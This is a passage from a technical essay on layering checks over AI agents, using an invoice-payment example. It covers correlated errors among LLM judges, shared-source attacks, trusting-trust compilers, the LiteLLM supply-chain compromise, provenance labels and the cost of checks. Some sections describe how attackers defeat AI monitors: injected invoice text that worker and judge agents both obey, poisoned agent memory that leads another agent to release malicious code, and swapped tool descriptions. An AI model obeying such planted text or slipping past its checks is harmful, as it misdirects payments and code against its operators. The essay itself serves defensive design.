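Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, report what looks like the opposite of Kohli's result. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an agent's research report or coding session met a stated requirement, using 2,458 cases that people had already judged. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. The researchers conclude that errors depend more on the characteristics of each model than on the difficulty of the requirement.

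Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. These judges had error rates of 5% to 9% on reports and 11% to 15% on coding, and errors this rare overlap very little by chance. If "overlap" means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. The measured overlaps are three to four times as high and correspond to correlations of roughly 0.22 and 0.24.

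| | Research reports | Coding | Kohli's sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | about 4% | about 7% | about 19% |
| Overlap | 16.1% | 20.6% | about 42% |
| Correlation | about 0.22 | about 0.24 | 0.39 |
| What three such judges are worth | 2.1 votes | 2.0 votes | 1.7 votes |

The overlaps in the last column follow from Kohli's correlation and error rates. If "overlap" instead means the share of one model's errors that another repeats, chance alone would give about 7% and 13%, and the correlations for reports and coding would be only about 0.09. Under either definition, the errors coincide more often than by chance, but less often than in Kohli's results.

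So the findings are compatible, but a real difference remains, which the tasks may explain. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements. Their coding sessions also averaged 49,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), in which each judge could overlook something different, while Kohli's judges all read the same two sentences.

The overlap figures also combine misses (accepting bad work) with false rejections (refusing good work), which can never occur on the same case. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, while the other two tended to be permissive. A strict judge's errors are mostly false rejections and a permissive judge's are mostly misses, so their overall overlap can be low even if the permissive judge also makes every one of the strict judge's few misses. The invoice company needs to know the overlap on wrong drafts alone.

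### Four layers, one wrong date

Suppose an invoice dated 2 March reads "payment: 30 days". Under the company's agreement with the supplier, the 30 days run from delivery. The goods arrive on 20 March, so payment is due on 19 April. But the finance department has told every layer that an invoice is due 30 days after its date.

The reader enters 1 April as the due date. The worker adds 30 days to 2 March and gets the same date. The coordinator's judge, which is from another model family, confirms it. The executor checks that 1 April has come and sends the money, 18 days early and perhaps before anyone has inspected the goods.

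Every document is genuine and every sum is right. The four approvals all rest on one reading of "30 days", and a fifth check of the same rule would approve the payment too. Layers can share an assumption in several other ways:

| What the layers share | How they miss the same error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A misread specification | Every check counts from the invoice date | Someone else writes the rule from the supplier agreement |
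| A model family | Two models take the same smudged 1 for a 7 | Use a model with a different record of errors |
| A prompt | Every judge answers "Is this 30 days after the invoice date?" | Ask one judge which event starts the 30 days |
| A conversation history | The coordinator reads the worker's explanation of the date and follows it | Pass on the draft and the documents without the explanation |
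| A test suite | In every test invoice, the goods arrive on the invoice date, so both rules give the same answer | Someone else builds tests from agreements and past disputes |
| A summary | The reader noted "start date unclear", but the summary says only "due 1 April" | Keep the doubt in the field's provenance and attach the original |

The remedies for history and summaries conflict, because one hides the author's thinking and the other preserves it. The coordinator should receive the doubt without the argument that settled it. A field such as "start of payment period: not stated on invoice" does this, and a gate can block the draft until somebody fills in the answer.

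Gates can also repeat an error across retries. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a small model answered each maths problem eight times, and a rule-based program marked the answers. The program's errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts were worth about as much as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered strongly in answers written as fractions or roots. Xin acknowledges that some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems. Still, if a gate at the invoice company can't read a date written as "19.04.26", asking the reader to try again will often produce the same date in the same form.

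### What the remedies achieve

#### Another model

Replacing a second call to the same model with a call to a different one helps. In Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three of the different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Peng and colleagues found that repeating one judge removes random slips, but the benefit mostly ends after three to five votes because the judge's consistent errors remain.

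Picking judges from different companies does little to diversify their errors. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 within model families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the original nine were worth. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent. By a rough estimate, ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

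A company also shouldn't accept a much weaker model just because it is different. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test. In per-ring verification, a weak judge can't outvote a strong one because a single rejection stops the artefact, but its false rejections still delay genuine invoices. It is better to compare capable judges on the company's own wrong drafts and pick those that miss different ones.

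#### Another kind of evidence

Two checkers seem less likely to miss the same errors when they use different methods than when they only use different models. In Yang's test of harmful actions, two judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as expected if their errors were independent, while a judge and a set of text-pattern rules did so no more often than expected. This is only one test, but the difference is large. The rules' failures had little to do with what made an action hard for a language model to judge.

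*Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) describes a software-checking system that applies this principle. Its reviewers, drawn from a catalogue of up to 50 roles, all run on one base model. A majority vote to clear a program, however large, stands only if JBMC, a tool that examines a program's possible executions, has verified the same version of the code against the same property. However, JBMC's verdict covers only a declared range of inputs, and matching the versions doesn't show that the property is the right one to check.

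For the due date, the new evidence is the supplier agreement and the delivery record. A gate that reads both can find the error even if it uses no language model.

#### A checker that does not see the author's reasoning

Tsui's experiment supports presenting an artefact as external work, although the small recovery of natural errors suggests that the benefit is modest. Anthropic's coding judge became worse at catching overstepping when it saw the agent's explanations, which also supports this approach.

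Changing the prompt alone seems to do very little. When Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the answers, the panel stayed at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. These prompts all asked the same question, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help to give a judge a different task, such as finding out which event starts the payment period.

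#### A separately written contract

Hiding the author's reasoning from the checker does not help catch a misread specification if the checker reads the same specification. Knight and Leveson describe an older project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two specifications independently in a formal language, compared them mathematically and resolved the differences before anyone wrote the programs. Another team used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all, so they could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

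The effect of a second contract on reliability is largely unknown. Shape of Code notes that people often blame a shared specification for shared mistakes, but that there is no known published study testing this. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from their specification. The case for a second contract therefore rests mostly on logic. At the invoice company, somebody who works out the due date from the supplier agreement, without seeing the finance department's rule, has a chance to notice that the two differ.

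The same separation should apply to the tests. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson argue that if programmers tend to make a particular mistake, the people who create test data probably do too. They cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

#### Required diversity

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) makes diversity a condition of approval. When an agent proposes a change to a company's cloud systems, an ordinary program selects two, four or seven judges, depending on the risk. The program limits the overlap in their model families and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and excludes pairs whose past errors were too closely correlated. Approval requires enough weighted votes and no confident veto from a judge in a critical role. The gate that makes the change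 then repeats the selection, so nobody can substitute a more lenient panel.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 120 unsafe changes, five times each.

| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% |
| A panel of judges on one model | 21.0% |
| The full system with one general role for all judges | 14.8% |
| The full system without the diversity requirement | 6.9% |
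| The full system | 0.3% |

The panel on one model did no better than a single agent reviewing its own proposal, which fits the other evidence. Some of the fall from 21.0% to 0.3% must come from better judges, because the one-model panel used a compact model while the full system could also use two frontier models. The high figure for a general role is more informative, and suggests that giving judges different things to look for matters at least as much as changing the model they run on.

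He and Yu generated the scenarios from their own templates and did not test payments. They also simulated higher correlations between the judges' errors, and when the errors were fully correlated, the full system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. The selection rule limits the correlation of each pair of judges, but Chen's proof shows that a panel can satisfy every such limit while all its members fail together. He and Yu estimated those correlations from just 100 scenarios in three fields, which makes rare shared failures very hard to detect.

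### What diversity cannot cure

Some errors, like those on the 17 maths problems, are hard for any judge to catch. A new judge might be the first to catch one, but its newness alone is no reason to expect that. Using different checks also can't supply a fact that none of them looks up, or correct false data that every layer receives.

Disagreement between diverse checks doesn't show which one is right. If a new judge reads the supplier agreement and objects to 1 April, four layers still support that date. The company would send the payment if it went by majority vote, so it has to treat the objection as a reason to read the agreement.

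Diversity can also decrease over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. The same could happen if the company adjusted all its judges after every incident using one list of past mistakes. Each judge would improve on the listed errors, and the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that all the judges miss.

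No realistic amount of testing can establish that checks fail independently when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that two checks together miss no more than one wrong draft in a million, the invoice company would have to observe about three million wrong drafts without a joint miss. At its present error rate, that means 60 million drafts. Showing that the joint miss rate is below 1% is feasible. It takes about 300 wrong drafts without a joint miss, or 6,000 drafts in all, provided that somebody can establish by other means which ones were wrong.

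## A compromised common source: when every layer checks against the same bad data

In the wrong due date case, every document was genuine, but the four layers shared one wrong reading. Layers can also apply the right rule correctly and still approve a wrong payment if someone has altered a record, program or key that they all depend on.

Suppose the invoice company decides that two comparisons with the supplier register are too few, and has each of its four layers make one. A thief with access to the register then replaces a supplier's bank account number with their own and sends the company an invoice that shows the new number. The reader extracts the number and finds it in the register, as do the worker, the coordinator and the executor when they look it up. All four layers make the comparison correctly, but the company still pays the thief because the register itself is wrong.

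The remedies for shared assumptions do little here. Checkers from four different companies would all find the same number in the register, and a more accurate checker would be more likely to approve the payment.

Testing wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the company would run its tests with a register it believed to be correct. Suppose 15 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong account, as in the earlier estimate, and each of the four comparisons independently misses 10% of them. On average, 0.0015 wrong payments would get past all four. If one altered register entry affects a single payment in the same 1,000, that payment always goes out, so the true figure is more than 600 times as high.

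An attacker who wants to defeat four checks will look for whatever they have in common, so every extra check against the register makes the register a better target.

With a genuine invoice, the same fraud would fail at the first layer, because the invoice would show the supplier's real account and the register would show the thief's. The company would lose this protection if it copied the account number from the register to avoid misreading digits on the invoice, or if a clerk settled every mismatch in the register's favour.

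### What layers can have in common

| Common source | What an attacker alters or takes | Why several layers accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Business records | A supplier's account in the register | Every comparison with the register gives a match |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory | A supplier agreement in the document store, or a saved note that an account is "confirmed" | Every layer that searches the store finds the same false text |
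| Text that carries instructions | The wording of an invoice line | The worker and the judge both read the line, and both may obey it |
| Tool descriptions | The description of the supplier look-up tool | Every agent relies on the same false account of what the tool does |
| The shared policy file | The payment limit | Every gate enforces the new limit |
| The base model | The model behind the reader and the judges | Extraction and judgement go wrong together |
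| A software library | The program that opens invoice files | Every layer receives the same false text |
| Signing keys | The coordinator's key | Every later layer accepts a forged approval as genuine |

Stored memory is dangerous because the harm can come long after the attack. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, compares this delay to the gap between check and use. In its example, an outsider leaves a hostile comment on a proposed software change. One agent archives a summary of the comment, and another later retrieves it as trusted background and releases malicious code. At the invoice company, a note saved in March that a supplier has confirmed its new bank could satisfy the coordinator in June, when nobody remembers the email behind it.

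Zou and colleagues object to placing security rules inside the model's own context, because one successful injection, meaning text that the model mistakes for a command, can subvert both the rules and the actions they guard. They put the checks in a separate program that controls the agent's only routes to models, tools and storage.

Agents usually choose tools by reading short, plain-language descriptions. Hegelich and colleagues cite earlier work on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. That work found that most of these descriptions have no cryptographic verification and that a tool's owner can replace a harmless tool with a malicious one after installation. Hegelich and colleagues propose giving each tool a certificate that includes hashes of its code and dependencies. The system recomputes the hashes at every call and blocks any tool that has changed.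 This detects later substitutions, but not a tool that was already malicious when it was registered.

A wrong policy file is hard to detect from inside the system. Zou and colleagues point out that a policy engine has no independent way to detect a policy that is too permissive, because the policy is its authority. If someone raises the payment limit from €10,000 to €1 million, every gate that reads the limit will enforce the new one as designed.

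Using a different model directly remedies only one common source in the table, the base model. It doesn't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief doesn't have to deceive any checker. The executor verifies the coordinator's signature, finds it valid and sends the money. AgentKernel has a similar weak point because a single registry signs every agent's identity. Zou and colleagues call the loss of the registry's key "catastrophic" for that part of the design.

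### Thompson's compiler

The classic statement of the problem, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), describes two changes to the C compiler of the Unix operating system. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. The first change made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and compile it to accept a secret password as well as the real one. The second made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes into the new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source, and the login program would keep its back door "with no trace in source anywhere".

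After that, any number of people could review the source of both programs and correctly find nothing wrong with it. Recompiling everything wouldn't help, since that would use the tampered compiler. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He demonstrated this with a compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, and the lower the level, the harder the tampering is to find.

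### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that can expose such a compiler, from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. The obvious test is to compile the source with a second compiler and compare the two executables. It fails because two honest compilers normally produce different executables from the same source. Wheeler's test makes the comparison one step later. In a common case, the makers of a compiler have used it to compile its own source, and the test then goes as follows:

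1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler. The result should equal the suspect, bit for bit. A tampered compiler can pass this step too, but a failure shows that the testers do not control everything that affects the result.
2. Compile the same source with a trusted compiler of different origin. This produces a new compiler, whose bytes will differ from the suspect's.
3. Use the new compiler to compile the source again.
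4. Compare this second result with the suspect, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the result of compiling source s with compiler X, A is the suspect and T is the trusted compiler, the suspect passes when:

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

If a different program compiled the suspect, step 2 uses that program's source instead.

The method works because the new compiler and an untampered suspect implement the same source. They behave the same way even though their bytes differ, just as two compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different executables that both print 4. They must therefore produce the same output when they compile the same source. A tampered suspect contains code that the source lacks. Steps 2 and 3 never run the suspect, so it cannot add that code to their output, and the comparison fails.

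#### What the test proves and assumes

Wheeler formally proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means that the executable corresponds to its source. Another proof shows that a match always occurs under normal conditions, such as when nobody has rigged the compilers. A mismatch therefore shows that some assumption is false, but not necessarily that there was an attack. Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the large, industrially used GCC and a small compiler that had been maliciously corrupted for the test.

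The test assumes that the trusted compiler gives the source the meaning the language requires, and that the compiler the source describes always produces the same output from the same input. The testers also need good reason to believe that no hidden code in the trusted compiler, the computers, the comparison program or the tools used to obtain the files affects the test. The trusted compiler can be slow, and can even contain malicious code that doesn't affect the test.

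A match in diverse double-compiling doesn't show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The test would typically not detect such additions.

Using the trusted compiler as a separate check forces an attacker to subvert both compilers. If the defender used the trusted compiler for everything, the attacker would need to subvert only that one. The defender also chooses the trusted compiler, possibly after the attack, and can keep it secret.

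Wheeler defends this test against Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together. He argues that they studied accidental mistakes across a million inputs, whereas this test is meant to detect a deliberate and complicated change on one known input. Two unrelated compilers might both mistranslate an awkward line, but they are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying back door by accident. This is a good answer for sabotage but doesn't cover ordinary bugs, and Wheeler accepts that two compilers can occasionally make the same error and still match.

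The test depends on the compilers being independent of each other. Developers applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a safe starting point for building an operating system. They used three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later another compiler, tcc, and got identical results every time. Wheeler welcomed this but considered the added confidence limited, because the distributions shared many components, including the Linux kernel and a basic software library. An attack on one of those could have affected several tests at once.

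#### What carries over to agents

The gates, the controller and the libraries in an agent system are ordinary programs, so the method applies to them with little change. In a simpler version, which is often enough, separate teams build a program from its source on separately managed machines and compare the results. This detects whether someone swapped the finished program, but not whether a compiler that all the teams share is compromised.

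The method doesn't work well for language models. A company that rents a model has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training, so it can't rebuild the model and compare the two. It can ask a second model the same question, but untampered models often disagree, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Agreement is also weak evidence that the model is untampered, because a tampered model can behave normally on every question except the few that matter to the attacker.

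Business records can't be rebuilt from source code either, since the right bank account is a fact about the supplier. But checking whether two account numbers match is as easy as Wheeler's comparison. The second number has to reach the company by a route that doesn't pass through the register.

### A library that many agents shared

In March 2026, attackers altered LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call hundreds of different language models. A company could run each layer on a different model and still depend on LiteLLM in every layer.

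In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, report that LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and that version 1.82.8 followed soon after. They say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS England (2026), in an alert to health organisations, put the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for about three hours. The added code could steal secrets from the computer, and it ran whenever Python started in the environment where the package was installed, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

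Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* (2026) reports that researchers at the security companies Endor Labs and JFrog found the malicious code in the published packages but not in the source repository. As with Thompson's compiler, the source code people could read did not match the program their computers ran. But this attack was easier to detect, because anyone who built the package from the public source would have got something different from the published version.

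The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to look for security problems in its own software. Using the scanner had made LiteLLM depend on it. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (METU, 2026), a notice from a Turkish university, quotes LiteLLM's belief that the compromise began with Trivy. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) also traces it to an earlier attack on Trivy, which many development teams use.

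None of the invoice company's four layers would have caught this, because they check payments, and the payments could have stayed correct while the thief copied the company's passwords and keys. A gate at installation could have caught it by accepting only versions the company had already examined. According to METU, customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because it fixed the exact version of every library.

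LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) later listed hashes for the versions the company had audited and announced a clean release from a rebuilt process with isolated environments. Hashes help only if they arrive by a different route from the package, because someone who can replace a file can usually replace a hash stored beside it. Separating permissions also limits the damage. If only the executor's machine holds the bank credentials, and LiteLLM isn't installed there, a thief may run up the company's language model bill but can't use those credentials to send money.

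A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 went as far as the signing stage. Hegelich and colleagues, citing Binance's update and a later analysis, put the amount affected at about $6.34 billion. The attackers compromised one developer's computer, moved through an internal AI tool to two engineers who worked on the wallets, and then reached the service that signs transfers, where they obtained 50 authorisations. A later layer that verified the signatures would have found them valid. A check before signing that required approval from someone outside the wallet team probably had the best chance of stopping the theft.

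### Mapping what each check depends on

LiteLLM's scanner would have been easy to leave off a list of the company's dependencies, because people tend to think of a checker as protection. A useful map therefore starts from the checks. For each one, the designer writes down the records it reads, the model and software it runs on, the key that signs its verdict, and everyone who can change any of these. Part of the map for the invoice company might look like this:

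| Fact | Layers that check it | What they consult | Who can change that | A second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | All four | Supplier register | Purchasing staff | A call to the number in the signed supplier agreement |
| Price | Worker | Purchase order | Purchasing staff | The manager who ordered the goods |
| Not yet paid | Coordinator | Payment history | Finance staff | The bank's statement |
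| Payment limit | Executor | Policy file | System administrators | A limit that the bank enforces |
| Approval of the draft | Executor | Coordinator's signature | Whoever runs the key service | For large payments, a person's approval with a separate key |

The fourth column shows that purchasing staff can change both the register and the purchase orders, so one dishonest employee, or someone with one stolen password, could invent an order and direct the payment for it. This problem isn't visible in the layers themselves.

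The map should also show where each source originates. Phoning the supplier is an independent check only if the phone number comes from an independent source. If the clerk takes it from the supplier register, the thief can change both the account and the phone number there, then answer the call.

### A second source with a different owner

A source is independent if it has a different owner, meaning the person or system whose permission is enough to change it. A nightly copy of the supplier register is stored elsewhere but has the same owner in practice, since it will contain the false account by the next morning. An older backup that nobody can edit is more useful, because it still shows the account from before the change. The bank's record of the last payment to the supplier also shows that account, although there won't be one for a new supplier.

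A mismatch may only mean that the supplier has changed banks, so the company should hold the payment and find out why the records differ instead of automatically trusting either source. Like the manual review of payments, this comparison can be limited to new and changed accounts.

For permissions, a system can combine several owners' rules by allowing only what all of them allow. AgentKernel does this with the permissions that the developer, the operator and the current context grant:

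effective permissions = developer's ∩ operator's ∩ context's

Suppose the developer's signed limit is €50,000 and the finance department sets €10,000. Someone who raises the finance department's limit to €1 million can still get no more than €50,000 through in one payment. Applying the lower limit works for permissions because the stricter one is safer. When two records of a fact conflict, such as two bank account numbers, neither is inherently safer, so the company has to find out which one is right.

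### Labels that a layer cannot improve

Each approval can make a piece of data look more reliable than it is. An account number from an email becomes a field in a record, then part of an approved draft, then part of an approved batch, although nobody has confirmed it. Provenance labels are meant to prevent this. Hegelich and colleagues give all data one of four trust labels, from best to worst:

Trusted, Sanitized, Derived, Untrusted

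A separate label marks data as Public or Sensitive. When an agent combines data, the result takes the worse label on each scale. A draft based on an Untrusted, Public invoice and a Trusted, Sensitive supplier agreement is therefore Untrusted and Sensitive. A shared file takes the label of the agent that writes it, and an agent that reads the file takes the file's label, so passing a number through three agents doesn't improve its label.

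Only certain named steps can improve a label, and they need close scrutiny. Removing hidden characters from a text makes it Sanitized, and a structured summary can turn Untrusted material into Derived material. The summary step keeps the system usable. A simpler scheme with a single "tainted" mark blocked 10 of the 12 harmless sequences that the full scheme allowed, because those 10 began with a message from outside. The risk is tolerable in a coding system because an agent with Derived data may edit files and run isolated tests but can't use the network.

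The same step would be a mistake for the invoice company, because a forged email still contains the forged account number after it has been summarized or stripped of hidden characters. Only a recorded confirmation from a source with a different owner should improve the label on a bank account, not a layer's summary, reformatting or approval.

Zou and colleagues label individual items in an agent's memory for a similar reason. If one session contains a user's preference, a private email and an extract from a web page, a single label for the session would mark everything as both untrusted and secret, and most of the memory would become unusable. AgentKernel identifies the passages that support each item and labels the item based on them. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between passages, so that a false item gets a better label than it should.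 The invoice company is less vulnerable to this because every field in its records already has separate provenance.

Labels are most easily lost when data enters an official record. If an employee copies an account number from an email into the supplier register, later checks show only that it came from the register, which everyone trusts. The entry should record where the number came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. The executor could then refuse to pay an unconfirmed account even if it matches the register. That would stop the fraud described at the start of this section, unless the thief could also edit the label.

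### Rechecking what the layers below claim

AgentKernel is designed so that no part accepts such labels unchecked. Its four parts establish who is acting, filter incoming text, manage memory and control actions, and each rechecks claims from the parts before it. The filter checks claims about identity, the memory manager compares provenance labels with the original passages, and the action controller compares the labels with the permissions that each tool declares. A false claim therefore has to pass several checks before it can do harm.

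Zou and colleagues state as a design principle that a compromise of one part does not cascade to the others. In their security analysis, however, they conclude that the parts have separate means of enforcement but not independent outcomes, because all four use the same provenance data. If the system misidentifies a sender, the filter may trust the message too much, the memory manager may then store it with too favorable a label, and the last part may permit too much. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured how the system performs under attack, so it isn't clear how often the rechecks would stop such a chain of errors.

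A recheck helps only to the extent that it uses evidence the false claim did not influence. Comparing a label with the original passage can expose a bad label, but it won't show whether the passage itself was forged. Comparing the label with a tool's declared permissions can expose a contradiction, but a false label that is consistent with those permissions will still pass.

At the invoice company, the executor should therefore do more than find the word "confirmed" beside an account number in the register. It should fetch the record of the phone call from a system that purchasing staff can't edit, and check that the record names the same supplier and account. A thief would then have to alter both systems, so no single employee or administrator should have the right to edit both.

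## What the checks cost in delay, money and complexity

To confirm a bank account, the executor now has to fetch the record of a phone call from a separate system, which adds a query, a password and another thing that can break. Every check the company adds creates burdens like these, and some are much larger than they look.

### A delay budget

Hegelich and colleagues timed their rules and their small local judge on the same 252 actions. The rules took a median of 31.5 microseconds per decision and the judge 142.3 milliseconds, about 4,500 times as long. If a job has ten steps, with two checks per step and one check running at a time, the delays add up as follows:

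| Checker | One check | Twenty checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 31.5 microseconds | 0.63 milliseconds |
| Small local judge | 142.3 milliseconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Large judge, if it takes 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| Large judge that reasons at length, if it takes 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

The times for large judges are assumptions, because they vary with the provider, the model and the amount of text.

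The totals based on medians understate the likely delay. One in twenty of the small judge's calls took longer than 513 milliseconds, and if slow calls occur at random, 64% of jobs with twenty checks will include at least one call that slow. Gates can be slower too. Rules that also tracked data between steps took only 267 microseconds per step, but a gate that needs a purchase order has to wait for the purchasing system to reply.

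Hegelich and colleagues also tested a combination in which the rules decided and the judge only added a comment. The system waited for the comment, so every action took as long as the judge did, even though the judge could not change the outcome. A judge that cannot refuse an action should run in the background or be left out.

A programmer watching a coding agent will notice a minute's delay, but a few seconds don't matter to the invoice company because it pays its suppliers in a daily batch. Its serious delays come from waiting for people. If a draft waits four hours for a clerk, that is as long as 100,000 calls to the small judge would take.

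### The price of a refusal

If a large judge model costs €3 per million tokens read and €15 per million written, a check that reads 5,000 tokens of documents and writes 200 costs 1.8 cents, and twenty such checks cost 36 cents. A check that reads only two invoice lines and a rule, 300 tokens in all, and writes 20 costs about a tenth of a cent. Restricting what the judge reads therefore saves money as well as keeping out the producer's reasoning.

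Refusals of correct work usually cost more than tokens. If each of n checks independently refuses a share f of correct artefacts, the share refused at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If five checks each wrongly refuse 5% of correct drafts, and their errors are independent, 22.6% of correct drafts will be sent back at least once. For a company with 950 correct drafts and 50 wrong ones, that is about 215 correct drafts sent back. With twenty such checks, the share rises to 64%.

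Each refusal leads to at least one retry, and the amount of repeated work depends on how far back the draft goes. If five layers do equal amounts of work and each check refuses 5% of drafts, repeating only the layer just checked raises the total work by about 5%. Restarting the whole chain after every refusal raises it by 17%, or by 79% if there are twenty layers.

If five checks each wrongly refuse 5% of correct drafts, 22.6% of correct drafts come back when the checks' errors are independent, but only 5% when all five refuse the same drafts. Those drafts will probably fail again on the next attempt, though, so a person has to deal with them.

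If a clerk needs five minutes to clear a refused draft and costs the company €36 an hour, each false rejection costs €3. A check that refuses 5% of correct drafts then adds about 15 cents per correct draft, eight times the judge's token cost. A cheaper model that refuses slightly more correct drafts can easily cost more overall.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) shows how much false rejections can distort measured results. Rules checked every handoff in six simulated workflows, one running from a sales lead to an invoice. The first version of the paper reported better results with the checks in all six, but half of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success. Elina read all 94 stops and found 35 false alarms. When such stops count as failed work, the checked system scores worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows.

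That way of counting is harsh, because in practice a clerk could release a correct invoice that a rule had stopped. The tests also contained many planted defects, so the 37% share of false alarms is a poor guide to a normal working day, when there would be fewer real errors to stop. But ordinary programming mistakes caused the false alarms. Eight occurred because a rule treated a valid empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing information.

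Stopping bad work early can also save money, because later agents never run. In the sales workflow, Elina measured a 47% saving on model calls, excluding stops that couldn't be traced to a real defect. The invoice company should expect a much smaller saving. If 5% of its drafts are wrong and the checks stop each one halfway, it saves 2.5% of its model calls.

### How many checks are worth buying

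Han gives a formula for the number of checks that maximises the value of right answers minus the cost of checking. Let U be the value of a right answer, c the cost of one check and ᾱ the average miss rate. If misses are independent, the best number is roughly:

k* ≈ ln(U/c) / ln(1/ᾱ)

If some errors are harder to catch than others, and their miss chances follow the beta distribution from Han's cascade model, it is roughly:

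k* ≈ (Uκb/c)^(1/(b+1))

Here b is the beta parameter that is large when nearly undetectable errors are rare, and κ is a constant that depends on the distribution and on the share of work that is initially right. In Han's example, where ᾱ is 0.3 and b is 1.63, κ is about 0.92. If a right answer is worth 1,000 times as much as a check costs, the company should buy about 6 checks if they are independent and about 16 if they are correlated. At 100,000 times, the numbers are about 10 and 92.

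More checks are worth adding when they are correlated than when they are independent. Independent checks remove errors so quickly that a seventh would catch almost nothing. Correlated checks each catch less and leave more errors behind, so another can still be worth adding. Even so, 0.9% of accepted answers are wrong after 16 correlated checks, compared with 0.07% after 6 independent ones.

The formula assumes that checks never reject correct work, but the company can include the average cost of false rejections in c. With the prices above, checking 1,000 drafts costs €18 in tokens and about €142 in clerks' time, for a total of about €160. The next table divides this total by the number of wrong payments each extra check stops, starting from 50 wrong drafts and a 10% miss rate.

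| Check | Stopped if misses are independent | Cost per wrong payment stopped | Stopped if the correlation is 0.3 | Cost per wrong payment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | €4 | 45 | €4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | €36 | 3.15 | €51 |
| 3 | 0.45 | €356 | 0.90 | €178 |
| 4 | 0.045 | €3,556 | 0.38 | €426 |
| 5 | 0.0045 | €35,556 | 0.19 | €835 |

If a wrong payment costs €1,000 on average after recoveries, the company should stop at three checks when misses are independent and at five when they are correlated. With correlated misses, it pays for two more checks and still sends out almost eight times as many wrong payments.

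Adding a different kind of check is usually better value than repeating the same kind. After two correlated checks, 1.85 wrong drafts remain. A third check of the same kind stops 0.90 of them. An independent check with the same miss rate would stop 1.67, so the company could pay nearly twice as much for it and still spend less per wrong draft stopped. If the remaining errors are ones that this kind of check can't detect, another check of the same kind costs €160 and stops none of them.

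### Ways to save, and what each one risks

Running gates before judges saves work because the judge never reads a draft that a gate has refused. The saving is small when most drafts are right. If the gates refuse 50 of 1,000 drafts, the judge still reads 950. Larger savings require a gate that can also accept drafts without sending them to the judge, as the fixed rules in front of Anthropic's coding judge do. The invoice company could let a gate accept every line whose wording exactly matches the purchase order and send only the rest to the judge. But nothing would then check the meaning of the accepted lines, and a dishonest supplier who had seen the order could copy its wording to get a line accepted.

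Checks at the same boundary can run in parallel. Four judges that take three seconds each then add a little over three seconds instead of twelve. The company pays for all four even when the first would have refused the draft, and it has to decide what to do if they disagree. It can also let the next layer start work before the verdict arrives and discard the result if the draft is refused. That is safe only if the next layer can't send anything out or write to shared records in the meantime. If it stores a note that the supplier's account is "confirmed", the note may remain after the draft is discarded.

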